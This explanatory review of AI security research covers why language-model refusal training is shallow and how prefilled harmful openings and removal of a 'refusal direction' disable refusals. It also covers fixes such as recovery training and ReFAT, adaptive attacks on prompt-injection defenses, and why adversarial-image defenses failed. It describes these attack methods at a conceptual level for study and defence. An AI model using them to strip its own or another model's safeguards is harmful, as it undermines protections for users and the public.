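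In both the Llama and Gemma families, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would. The researchers confirmed this by supplying the beginning of the answer. The chat version of Llama 2 went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when given five tokens and 57.0% of the time when given 40. This would also explain why Wei and colleagues' enthusiastic openings worked.

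The probability of a complete harmful answer h is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Training can bring this close to zero by reducing only the first factor, and little in the training process pushes the second down. People who write example refusals don't start them with half a harmful answer. A model that always opens with an apology never produces the harmful openings that reinforcement learning could penalize. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) later derived the same pattern mathematically, showing conditions under which training mainly changes the early tokens.

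### Two trial fixes

Qi and colleagues tested their diagnosis by trying to make refusals go deeper. They wrote "recovery examples", each consisting of a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and then a refusal r. In half the cases k was zero, as in ordinary refusal training, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 to minimize

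0.2 · E[−log P(r | x, h_≤k)] + 0.8 · E[−log P(y′ | x′)]

The first term rewards the model for refusing even after a harmful beginning to its answer. The second uses harmless requests x′ and the model's own original answers y′ to keep the model as helpful as before. The method needed only 256 harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates before and after this training.

| Attack | Before | After |
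|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimized string added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The first two attacks closely resemble the training examples, so the other two are better tests of the diagnosis. Both became less effective, but the optimized strings still worked on nearly a fifth of the requests. Helpfulness fell only slightly, with the model's answers beating those of a reference model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

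The other fix protects a model during fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned the same chat model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. They therefore designed an objective that resists changes to those tokens. It multiplies the usual training signal for token t by a weight

w_t = 2σ(β_t · [log P_original(y_t) − log P_new(y_t)])

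where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The weight starts at 1, when the new model is identical to the original, and shrinks as the new model becomes more likely than the original to produce the token. The constant β_t controls how fast it shrinks. Qi and colleagues set it to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely, the weight is about 0.02 if β_t is 2, but still 0.89 if β_t is 0.1. Training therefore almost stops changing the opening of a reply while it continues to shape the rest.

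With this objective, fine-tuning on the harmful examples led to an attack success rate of 4.6% instead of 88.9%. The model learned ordinary tasks almost as well, though its accuracy on math problems reached 37.4% instead of 41.7%. The protection works only if a company controls the fine-tuning, for example by selling it as a service, because anyone with a copy of the weights can choose a different objective. The researchers warned that future adaptive attacks might defeat both fixes.

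### How the fixes held up

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested recovery training by supplying the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer, five times the maximum in Qi and colleagues' examples. A Gemma 2 model with recovery training refused to continue 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the same model without it refused at most 1.3% of the time. The training had some effect well beyond the depth it covered, but the effect faded. These figures may be slightly low, because the test counted only refusals within the next 50 tokens.

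Other results were worse. Recovery training didn't protect Gemma 2 from one attack that disguises requests by rewriting them. The attack succeeded 94% of the time with the training and 92% without it. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless data lowered the refusal rate after a 100-token opening from 90% to 10%. Zhang and colleagues also report that recovery training makes models refuse harmless requests more often, but that doesn't seem to hold for every model. Gemma 2 refused 12.8% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests with the training and 14.0% without it.

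When the original test was repeated on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The model is far more capable than those of 2023, so this result agrees with Wei and colleagues' prediction about scale.

The models still represented the harm internally. When researchers inserted the tag that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer, many models stopped and refused. A probe that used the model's activity at that tag caught nearly all harmful answers, even 2,500 tokens in. Refusal training had evidently given the models a way to recognize harm that they didn't normally use once they had begun an answer.

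The constraint on fine-tuning also has a mixed record. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) reports that defenses covering only the first few tokens stop shallow fine-tuning attacks but do little against deeper ones. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) also constrains particular tokens, but chooses them by how much safety training changed their probabilities, not by their position. Its method held attack success to 6–9% on one benchmark and 14–30% on another. *Safety Anchor* (2026) argues that constraints on a model's internal state are generally easy to bypass, because a large network has many other ways to relearn harmful behavior.

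The diagnosis has held up better than either fix. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) adapted the per-token comparison to evaluate a new order of training. The new order suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100 and made the models more resistant to harmful openings. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. Its remedy relies on the early tokens mattering most, and has the model use them to assess the request explicitly before it answers.

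### A direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the cause inside 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless requests, and took the difference between the averages as a candidate "refusal direction". The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed this direction, and refused harmless ones when they added it. One model, for example, declined to discuss the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

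Like steering with persona features, these tests come close to Woodward's surgical interventions. Removing the direction barely affected most other abilities, although scores on a test of truthfulness fell consistently. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know what the direction represents, and that it might be harm or danger instead of refusal.

The finding gave people a simpler, less compute-intensive way to remove refusals from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Within three months, it also led to a defense, presented in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first tested whether ordinary jailbreaks work through the same direction. Four quite different attacks all weakened it, and restoring it to its normal level almost completely stopped the attacks from working.

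The training method ReFAT suppresses the refusal direction while the model processes a harmful request and trains the model to refuse anyway. The model has to learn to recognize harm without its most obvious signal. Because the direction shifts as the model learns, the researchers recalculated it every four training steps.

The table compares attack success rates for the original Mistral-7B and for versions trained in three different ways, which helps show how much the explanation contributed. One of the three methods, continuous adversarial training, searches for the most damaging changes to the input without using any theory of refusal.

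| Training | Optimized string | Request rewritten by another model | Refusal direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% | 70.0% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 19.9% | 45.7% | 67.2% |
| ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% |

ReFAT and ordinary refusal training used the same data, so the large gap between them comes from suppressing the direction. Continuous adversarial training did almost as well as ReFAT against optimized strings, which suggests that developers could have gotten part of the improvement without the explanation. But it needed roughly ten times as much computation and was much weaker against the other two attacks.

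ReFAT still failed on some attacks that made the model use another language or slang. Yu and colleagues had calculated the direction from a narrower range of language, so this failure looks like another case of mismatched generalization.

### More than one direction

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues showed that the refusal direction is not unique. They used an optimization procedure, rather than averages of a model's activity, to search for directions that control refusal, and found cones of them. A cone contains every combination λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ of n perpendicular directions in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. All the models they tested had such cones, with up to five dimensions.

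Perpendicular directions can still influence each other as activity passes through later layers. The researchers therefore also looked for directions that stay equally strong when one of the others is removed, and found several. They take this as evidence of separate mechanisms, but acknowledge that using the same target responses in every search may have kept them from finding fully distinct ones.

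The result means that the word "single" in Arditi and colleagues' title is inaccurate, but it doesn't contradict their experiments, which showed only that each model has at least one such direction. It is also a reason to be cautious about ReFAT, which trains a model to keep refusing when one direction is removed, because other directions can also switch off refusal.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) partly reconciled the two accounts. The researchers calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions clearly differed, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model phrased the refusal.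 Removing the safety direction left in place 30% to 50% of refusals of incomplete or impossible requests. A single direction can therefore be used to control refusal, even though refusal has a more complicated structure.

That control has limits. In a small experiment, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that strengthening the best single direction restored no refusals under a strong attack that supplied the start of the answer. *Minionese* (2026) describes earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, which found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a model could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak stopped it from refusing. That fits the harm signal that Zhang and colleagues detected in the middle of harmful answers.

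### Do all jailbreaks exploit the same weakness?

Yu and colleagues concluded from their four attacks that jailbreaks share a general mechanism. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, using 10,800 jailbreak attempts with 35 attack methods. They trained probes to predict from a model's activity whether an attempt would succeed. On new attempts with familiar methods, the probes were right at least 70% of the time in all five models and more than 80% in three. On a method missing from their training data, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than chance. The only clear exception was a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning.

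If every jailbreak changed the same feature of the request, a probe trained on some methods should work on the others. Because their probes did not transfer this way, Kirch and colleagues infer that different attacks exploit different features. This inference could be wrong, since a probe may learn superficial signs of the attacks in its training data and miss a cause that they share. But they also used the probes to alter the models' activity, and compliance changed as predicted, so the features were not merely superficial.

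Both findings could be correct if different attacks start from different features but weaken the same refusal signal. Attacks that supply the beginning of an answer may bypass that signal, since they take effect after the model normally decides whether to refuse. The evidence therefore suggests that no single cause explains every jailbreak, but different attacks may still share a step that a defense like ReFAT can protect.

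### Can an explanation help attackers first?

Attackers may be able to use an explanation before defenders can. Wei and colleagues used the two causes they identified to design new attacks, and Arditi and colleagues showed how to remove refusals in the same paper that reported the refusal direction. The defense ReFAT appeared three months later, but that delay understates the problem for open-weight models. A company can retrain a model it hosts, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

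Arditi and colleagues reply that people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning, so their finding made misuse only marginally easier. They also argue that policymakers need to know how fragile current safeguards are. This reply depends on how much harm the models could do, and Arditi and colleagues expected the risk to grow as models improved.

A stronger reply is that developers who don't know the cause of a vulnerability are unlikely to fix it and can only respond to attacks one at a time, as Anthropic seems to have done with role-play attacks on Claude v1.3. ReFAT is good evidence for this because it requires the refusal direction and achieved much more than ordinary refusal training on the same data.

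This argument is stronger for publishing the cause than for publishing a ready-made attack. Wei and colleagues separated the two by informing OpenAI and Anthropic in advance and withholding the exact prompts for their strongest attacks. This is harder with the refusal direction, because the experiment that shows it controls refusal is also a way to turn refusal off.

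## Why defenses against adversarial images only seemed to work

ReFAT and recovery training made some attacks on language models harder, although others still worked. Many earlier defenses for image classifiers gave almost no protection, even though they had done well in their designers' own tests. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, explains why. It covers the defenses and how people tested them, but not why tiny changes to an image fool classifiers, which researchers still dispute.

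### What a gradient tells an attacker

An image classifier takes the brightness values of an image and gives each possible label a score. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier wants a small change to the image that makes the classifier choose the wrong label. The attacker can't try every possible change, because even a tiny photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten labels, has 3,072 values.

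The gradient makes the search manageable. For each value, it gives the direction and rate at which the classifier's error would change if that value rose slightly. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, moves every value a small step in the harmful direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats:

x_(k+1) = Proj(x_k + α · sign(∇L(x_k, y)))

Here L is the error for the correct label y, α is the step size, and Proj pulls back any value that has moved further than the threat model allows. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is about 8 of 256 brightness levels.

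A defense can stop this attack by making the classifier robust, so that no harmful change exists within the limit, or by hiding which direction to change the image. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the error depends on one value x as L = 2x. The gradient is 2, so the attacker knows to raise x. Now suppose a defense rounds x to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Moving x from 0.52 to 0.53 has no effect, because both round to 0.5, so the gradient is 0 and the attack stops. But raising x to 0.56 makes it round to 0.6, which raises the error from 1.0 to 1.2. The harmful change still exists, and the defense only prevents the attacker from using the gradient to find it.

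Athalye and colleagues call this an obfuscated gradient when it follows from the design of the defense. They found three forms and a way around each.

| Form | What hides the gradient | How an attacker recovers it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step such as rounding, which makes the gradient missing or wrong | Replace that step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient |
| Stochastic | Random changes to the image or network, so that each gradient reflects one random draw | Average the gradient over many draws |
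| Vanishing or exploding | A very long chain of calculations, which makes the gradient uselessly small or large | Rewrite the search so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the chain |

The first method works because most of these steps change the image very little. If a defense applies a step g before the classifier f, and g(x) is close to x, the attacker can run the full defense as usual but calculate the gradient as though g did nothing:

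∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

In the rounding example, this restores the gradient of 2. The approximation is slightly wrong at each step, but over many steps it is good enough to find a harmful change.

### Nine defenses from one conference

The researchers tested nine defenses that ICLR had accepted in 2018. Their designers claimed that all nine were robust against attackers who know everything about the system except its random choices, but gave no mathematical proof. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partly, within the threat models the designers had chosen.

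One of the six defenses randomly resized each image and added a border of random width. Its designers considered an attack that covered all the random choices "computationally impossible". But averaging the gradient over random draws was enough to reduce the classifier's accuracy under attack from 32.8% to zero.

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from an image generator before classifying it. The generator could produce adversarial images, so a perfect version of the defense would have given no protection. The real version replaced images imprecisely, which disrupted the attack and limited its success rate to 45%.

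The other two of the nine used adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout training and teach it to classify the altered images correctly. The training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the worst-case loss, averaged over the training images. Athalye and colleagues couldn't lower either defense's accuracy below what its paper had reported. The stronger of the two kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit.

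Some of the broken defenses left models less robust than they would have been without them. Thermometer encoding turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, a bit like the mercury in a thermometer. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced that to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. The encoding had weakened the attacks used in training, so the model never learned to resist strong ones.

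### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defense may be hiding gradients:

- An attack that takes one large step does better than one that takes many small steps.
- An attacker who can't see inside the model does better than one who can.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change sometimes fails.
- Random guessing finds harmful changes where the gradient-based search finds none.
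- Raising the limit does not raise the attack's success.

A properly working attack should not give any of these results. An attacker who can see inside a model, for example, could always ignore the extra information, so doing worse with it means the search has gone wrong.

This example uses invented numbers to show how to use the third sign. Two defended classifiers each label the same 1,000 images correctly and are then tested with the same attack, which is meant to change the labels.

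| Largest change allowed (brightness levels) | Successful attacks on A | Successful attacks on B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 200 | 450 |
| 16 | 230 | 780 |
| 64 | 240 | 990 |
| No limit | 240 | 1,000 |

At the usual limit of 8 levels, A has 80% accuracy under attack, compared with 55% for B. Without a limit, every attack should succeed, because the attacker may replace a photo of a cat with a photo of a truck. Yet the attack on A still fails on 760 images, so it is missing successful changes that certainly exist. Its 800 failures at the 8-level limit are therefore very weak evidence that A is robust. They don't show that A is weak either, and the designers would need a better attack to find out. The attack on B doesn't show this problem, although a stronger one might still reduce B's accuracy below 55%.

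The designers of thermometer encoding had published one of these signs themselves. Adversarial images made for a different model reduced the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while their direct attack left it at 80%. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry found another case while working on *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. A complicated classifier of handwritten digits had kept some of its accuracy in tests that allowed changes large enough to turn every image a uniform gray. Trying a few thousand random changes on each image brought its accuracy below 50%. The classifier was so erratic that it mislabeled even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image until it was mislabeled.

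Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but some later designers treated a clean result as proof. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, examined a defense that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs. In one test, the defense appeared to raise accuracy under attack from 50.9% to 60.6%. When they averaged the gradient over the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made the network less robust.

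### From a diagnosis to standard tests

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of proposed defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defenses and got around every one. Most added no robustness, though a few kept some. The designers had often tested their defense with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack to their own.

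One of the thirteen defenses directly tested the 2018 diagnosis because its designers hid the gradient on purpose. If it had worked, it would have contradicted the view that hiding gradients is a basic flaw. Their "k-winners-take-all" network keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image then switch different parts of the network on and off, so the gradient at any point is useless a short distance away. Tramèr and colleagues got around this by averaging the gradient over thousands of slightly altered copies of each image. The network's accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 13.1% to zero, and a version with adversarial training fell from 50.0% to 0.16%.

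Hidden gradients did not explain all thirteen failures. One defense added noise to each image and flagged it as adversarial if the classifier's scores changed too much. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks, but they had tested it with attacks that pursued the wrong objective. Those attacks produced images that gave the classifier unusually high confidence or were unusually sensitive to noise. Tramèr and colleagues made images whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class and stayed stable under noise, and the detector caught none of them. They consider a badly chosen objective a deeper problem than a hidden gradient, because even a perfect search would find the wrong images.

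Carlini and colleagues published their guidelines in 2019, but *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that papers that tried to follow the guidelines could still get the evaluation wrong. To make strong testing routine, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks and needs no tuning for each defense. Three of the attacks use gradients, and the fourth only queries the model.

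One of the problems AutoAttack addresses shows how easily a gradient can disappear by accident. With the usual measure of error, the gradient shrinks as the probability p of the correct label approaches 1. If a classifier scores the correct label 2 and the only alternative 0, then p is about 0.88 and the gradient is usable. Multiply both scores by 100, and p is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1 and the gradient to 0. The classifier makes the same decisions as before, but now looks impossible to attack. Croce and Hein replaced the usual measure with a ratio:

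−(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the score of the correct label, the maximum is over the other labels, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Nearly all were less robust than the papers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, and it became the standard test for RobustBench, a public ranking (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020).

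RobustBench's rules closely follow the 2018 diagnosis. They exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, use randomness, or run an optimization loop on each image, which correspond roughly to the three forms of obfuscated gradient. AutoAttack also checks for the second warning sign automatically, displaying a warning if the attack that only queries the model finds noticeably more weaknesses than the gradient-based ones. The k-winners defense prompted this feature. Its paper had reported 52.4% accuracy for the version in the ranking. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.5%, and repeating the query-only attack from more starting points brought it down to 7.4%.

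Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool can replace an attack designed for a particular defense, because for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. AI agents that design new attacks may weaken this argument. In a March 2025 test, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (*AutoAdvExBench*) found that their agent broke only 13% of real defenses for image classifiers, and that a stronger language model broke 21%. Models have improved so much since then that these figures are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

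### The same mistake with language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defenses, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that several defenses with low attack success rates on a standard benchmark let through up to 50% of attacks that adjusted to them.

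The 2018 diagnosis could not have prevented this by itself, because gradients are much less useful against language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that text changes in whole tokens, so an attacker can't adjust it slightly along the gradient as with a pixel. Prompts also have no natural limit on how much an attacker may change them, and people still found better attacks than automated methods did. A designer who checked only for hidden gradients would miss most of what matters here. But the broader lesson still applies, since an attack on a language model can also fail because the attack is weak.

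The diagnosis still applies directly to attacks that rely on gradients. Model inversion attacks reconstruct a model's training images, and some privacy defenses work by changing the gradients those attacks follow. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that attacks with simple adaptive changes recovered substantially more private information than the fixed attacks researchers normally use.

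*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes similar tests for systems that restrict what an agent can do, such as CaMeL. The attacks would use full knowledge of a system's security policies and include attempts to forge the records of where data came from. Such tests would be informative even for CaMeL, because its guarantee depends on those records and policies.

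### An explanation worth more than the defenses

A developer in 2018 would have gained more from the diagnosis than from any of the seven defenses that relied on hidden gradients. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training would have weakened the developer's classifier while leading the developer to believe it was strong. The diagnosis did not protect any classifier, but it gave developers a reason to doubt that apparent strength and a way to check it.

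It also helped researchers see which defense was worth improving. Adversarial training had survived, and the best entries in RobustBench were still variants of it when Croce and colleagues described the ranking. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the most robust CIFAR-10 model at 75.3% accuracy under attack, compared with 47% for the version tested in 2018. The improvement came from work on the defense itself, such as adding training data. But the CIFAR-10 models in the ranking are on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than comparable models without adversarial training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that adversarial training scales poorly to large models and doesn't protect against kinds of change that the training didn't cover.

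It is less certain how much of the improvement in testing came from the diagnosis. Carlini and Wagner had already broken ten methods of detecting adversarial images in 2017, and Tramèr and colleagues credit community efforts and guidelines in general for the spread of adaptive attacks. The rules of RobustBench are better evidence of the diagnosis's influence, because they exclude particular designs for reasons given in the 2018 paper.

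ICML 2018 gave the paper one of its two Best Paper Awards, so the lack of a new defense did not count heavily against it. But the paper had an advantage over many explanations, because it implied that particular published defenses would fail, and the researchers released code that anyone could run to see them fail.

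## Competing explanations of adversarial images

A change too small for people to notice can make a classifier mistake a cat for a truck. Hidden gradients made weak defenses look strong, but they don't explain why this happens. Researchers have been trying to explain it for more than a decade, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still found no consensus. Several explanations turned out to be wrong or incomplete. Some of these still produced useful methods, but one misled a whole group of defenders.

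### Many small changes that add up

The first researchers to study the problem in deep networks suspected that the networks were too irregular. On this view, adversarial images sit in tiny pockets scattered among ordinary ones, much as rational numbers are scattered among the real numbers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued instead that the networks are too simple.

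Their argument starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a label by whether the total is above or below zero. For an image x with n inputs, the score is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. A change of ηᵢ to input i moves the score by wᵢηᵢ, which is largest when ηᵢ equals ε and has the same sign as wᵢ. The largest possible shift is therefore

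ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

where m is the mean absolute weight. With 1,000 inputs, a mean absolute weight of 0.1 and an ε of 0.01, the shift is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1. Each input contributes only 0.001 on average, yet an attacker who pushes the score down can take an image from 0.6 to −0.4 and change its label.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, random changes typically move the score by only about 0.03. This would explain why a classifier can tolerate random noise well and still fail under attack.

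Deep networks are not linear, but designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that the gradient could then take the place of the weights:

η = ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

This attack, the fast gradient sign method, needs only one gradient calculation. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it made a network misclassify 89.4% of the images when each pixel could change by a quarter of the full brightness range, which still leaves the digits readable to people.

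The linear account also helped explain why an image that fools one network often fools others. Scattered pockets would have to be in the same places in different networks, which seems unlikely. Networks trained on similar data, however, may well learn similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits for a deep network and gave them to two simpler classifiers, one nearly linear and one that responds only to inputs near particular points. When both the deep network and the simpler classifier were wrong, the nearly linear classifier chose the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the other classifier did so 54.3% of the time.

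A fast attack made adversarial training practical, because the earlier method of finding adversarial images was too slow to repeat throughout training. After the researchers trained a network on a mixture of ordinary and altered digits, its error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%, as the linear account predicts. But they measured the improvement with the same one-step attack they had used in training, so the result was weak evidence of protection against stronger attacks.

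### The objection to linearity

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) pointed out that the calculation leaves out the growth of the score itself, which also increases with the number of inputs if the inputs and weights stay similar. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 inputs in the example above raises the attacker's shift from 1 to 10, but it also raises the image's score from 0.6 to 6, so the attacker is no better off.

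They checked this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which gave a linear classifier about 50 times as many inputs per image. Its error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. The changes that fooled it on 99% of the digits were just as visible in the large images as in the small ones.

They also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half, so the most efficient way to change its answer is to lighten or darken the right half until people would change their answer too. Linearity and a large number of inputs are therefore not enough to cause adversarial examples.

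Even when linear classifiers fail, they fail somewhat differently from deep networks. To fool a linear classifier on MNIST, an attacker has to make a visible change that looks roughly like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. The changes that fool deep networks on photographs are usually invisible and look like noise. In a sound test, one large step along the gradient also works less well against deep networks than many small ones, whereas the two would work about equally well if the networks were close to linear.

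Tanay and Griffin proposed an alternative explanation. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier's boundary can tilt along a direction in which images hardly vary and still give nearly all of them the same labels as before. But the tilted boundary passes very close to the images, so a small change in the right direction moves an image across it. In one of their calculations, the variance in one direction is a millionth of the variance in the other, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of images.

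They found this tilting in linear classifiers of digits, where it grew as they relaxed the settings that limit overfitting. They suspected that deep networks do something similar but didn't test that. They also admitted that nobody knew how to prevent it there. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

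Mathematical results about high dimensions don't settle the matter either. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews proofs that every classifier must have adversarial examples if the data are spread widely enough in a high-dimensional space. Another proof shows that adversarial examples are avoidable if each class occupies a small enough region. Which result applies to photographs depends on their distribution, which nobody can write down.

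Linearity therefore failed as a general explanation, but the methods it produced did much better. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack described earlier, is essentially the fast attack repeated in small steps, and adversarial training with that stronger attack was the defense that held up in the 2018 tests. Both methods need only a gradient that points in a useful direction, not a network that is linear everywhere.

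### Altered images as outliers

Another early idea was that adversarial images lie outside the distribution of natural ones. Natural images have many regularities, and an attacker who adjusts pixels to fool a classifier has no obvious reason to preserve them. If adversarial images are outliers, a developer can leave the classifier as it is and add a separate detector that rejects anything unusual.

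Detecting altered images was attractive because attempts to classify them correctly kept failing. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors that other researchers had proposed in seven papers over about a year. Three used a second neural network to recognize altered images. Three looked for unusual statistical patterns in the image or in the classifier's internal activity, and two compared images with the distribution of natural ones. One blurred the image first, and the last checked whether the classifier's answer was stable when parts of the network were randomly switched off.

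Carlini and Wagner first used a strong attack that ignored the detector. Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse against it than their designers had believed. Then they designed attacks for each detector. In outline, these attacks look for an altered image x′ that minimizes

‖x′ − x‖² + c · [ℓ_classifier(x′) + ℓ_detector(x′)]

The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the classifier moves toward the label the attacker wants, and the third falls as the detector becomes less likely to flag the image. The constant c sets the weight of fooling the two networks relative to keeping the change small. The table gives results for four of the detectors.

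| What the detector uses | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker targets the detector |
|---|---|---|
| A second network that examines the image (digits) | Detects about 98% | Attack always succeeds, with changes about 10% larger |
| A second network that examines the classifier's inner layers (CIFAR-10) | Detects 81%, but also flags 28% of natural images | Attack succeeds, with changes 34% larger |
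| Distance from training images in the last hidden layer | Works on digits, fails on CIFAR-10 | Attack succeeds on digits, with changes 86% larger |
| Stability under random switching | Detects 75% on digits, 95% on CIFAR-10 | Attack succeeds 98% of the time, with changes about five times larger on CIFAR-10 |

All ten detectors failed against attacks designed for them. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two made a real difference only on simple datasets. The detector based on random switching held up best. On CIFAR-10, it forced attacks to make changes five times larger, but people still couldn't see them. It also relies least on the idea that adversarial images are outliers, since it tests whether the classifier's answer is stable rather than whether the image looks unusual.

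One of the failures shows how the outlier idea could seem so well supported. The detector's designers had used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a sum of patterns, ranked by how much the training images vary along them. Altered digits used the lowest-ranked patterns far more than natural digits did. Carlini and Wagner confirmed the difference and traced it to the blank border around MNIST digits. The lowest-ranked patterns consist mostly of border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero, and typical attacks changed those pixels slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no blank border. The designers had found a property of MNIST, and even there an attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged.

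The CIFAR-10 results also contradict the explanation more directly. One detector used the network's internal representation of an image to score how typical it was of the class the network assigned it to. In 80% of cases, the altered image scored as more typical than the original. A statistical test that compared whole sets of images could not distinguish 10,000 altered images from natural ones.

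The outlier idea is partly right, because many attacks do leave unusual traces. But a detector's designer needs every altered image that fools the classifier to look unusual. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* notes that researchers have since found adversarial examples that stay within the distribution of natural images. Carlini and Wagner's tests showed that none of the proposed telltale properties was intrinsic to adversarial images, but didn't prove that no such property exists.

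This is the clearest case of a wrong explanation misleading defenders. Some of them didn't start from an explicit theory but trained a second network and found that it worked on known attacks. Still, all ten detectors relied on some difference that an attacker supposedly couldn't remove. Testing that assumption would have taken little work compared with building the detectors. Running the border-pixel comparison on CIFAR-10 would have been enough to cast doubt on it, and Carlini and Wagner recommended testing future detectors on more than MNIST.

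### Too little training data

A third explanation concerns the amount of training data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) noticed that a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 labeled almost all of its training images correctly, even under attack. On new images, its accuracy was 87% without an attack but only 47% under one. The network could learn to be robust on the images it trained on, but that robustness didn't carry over to new ones.

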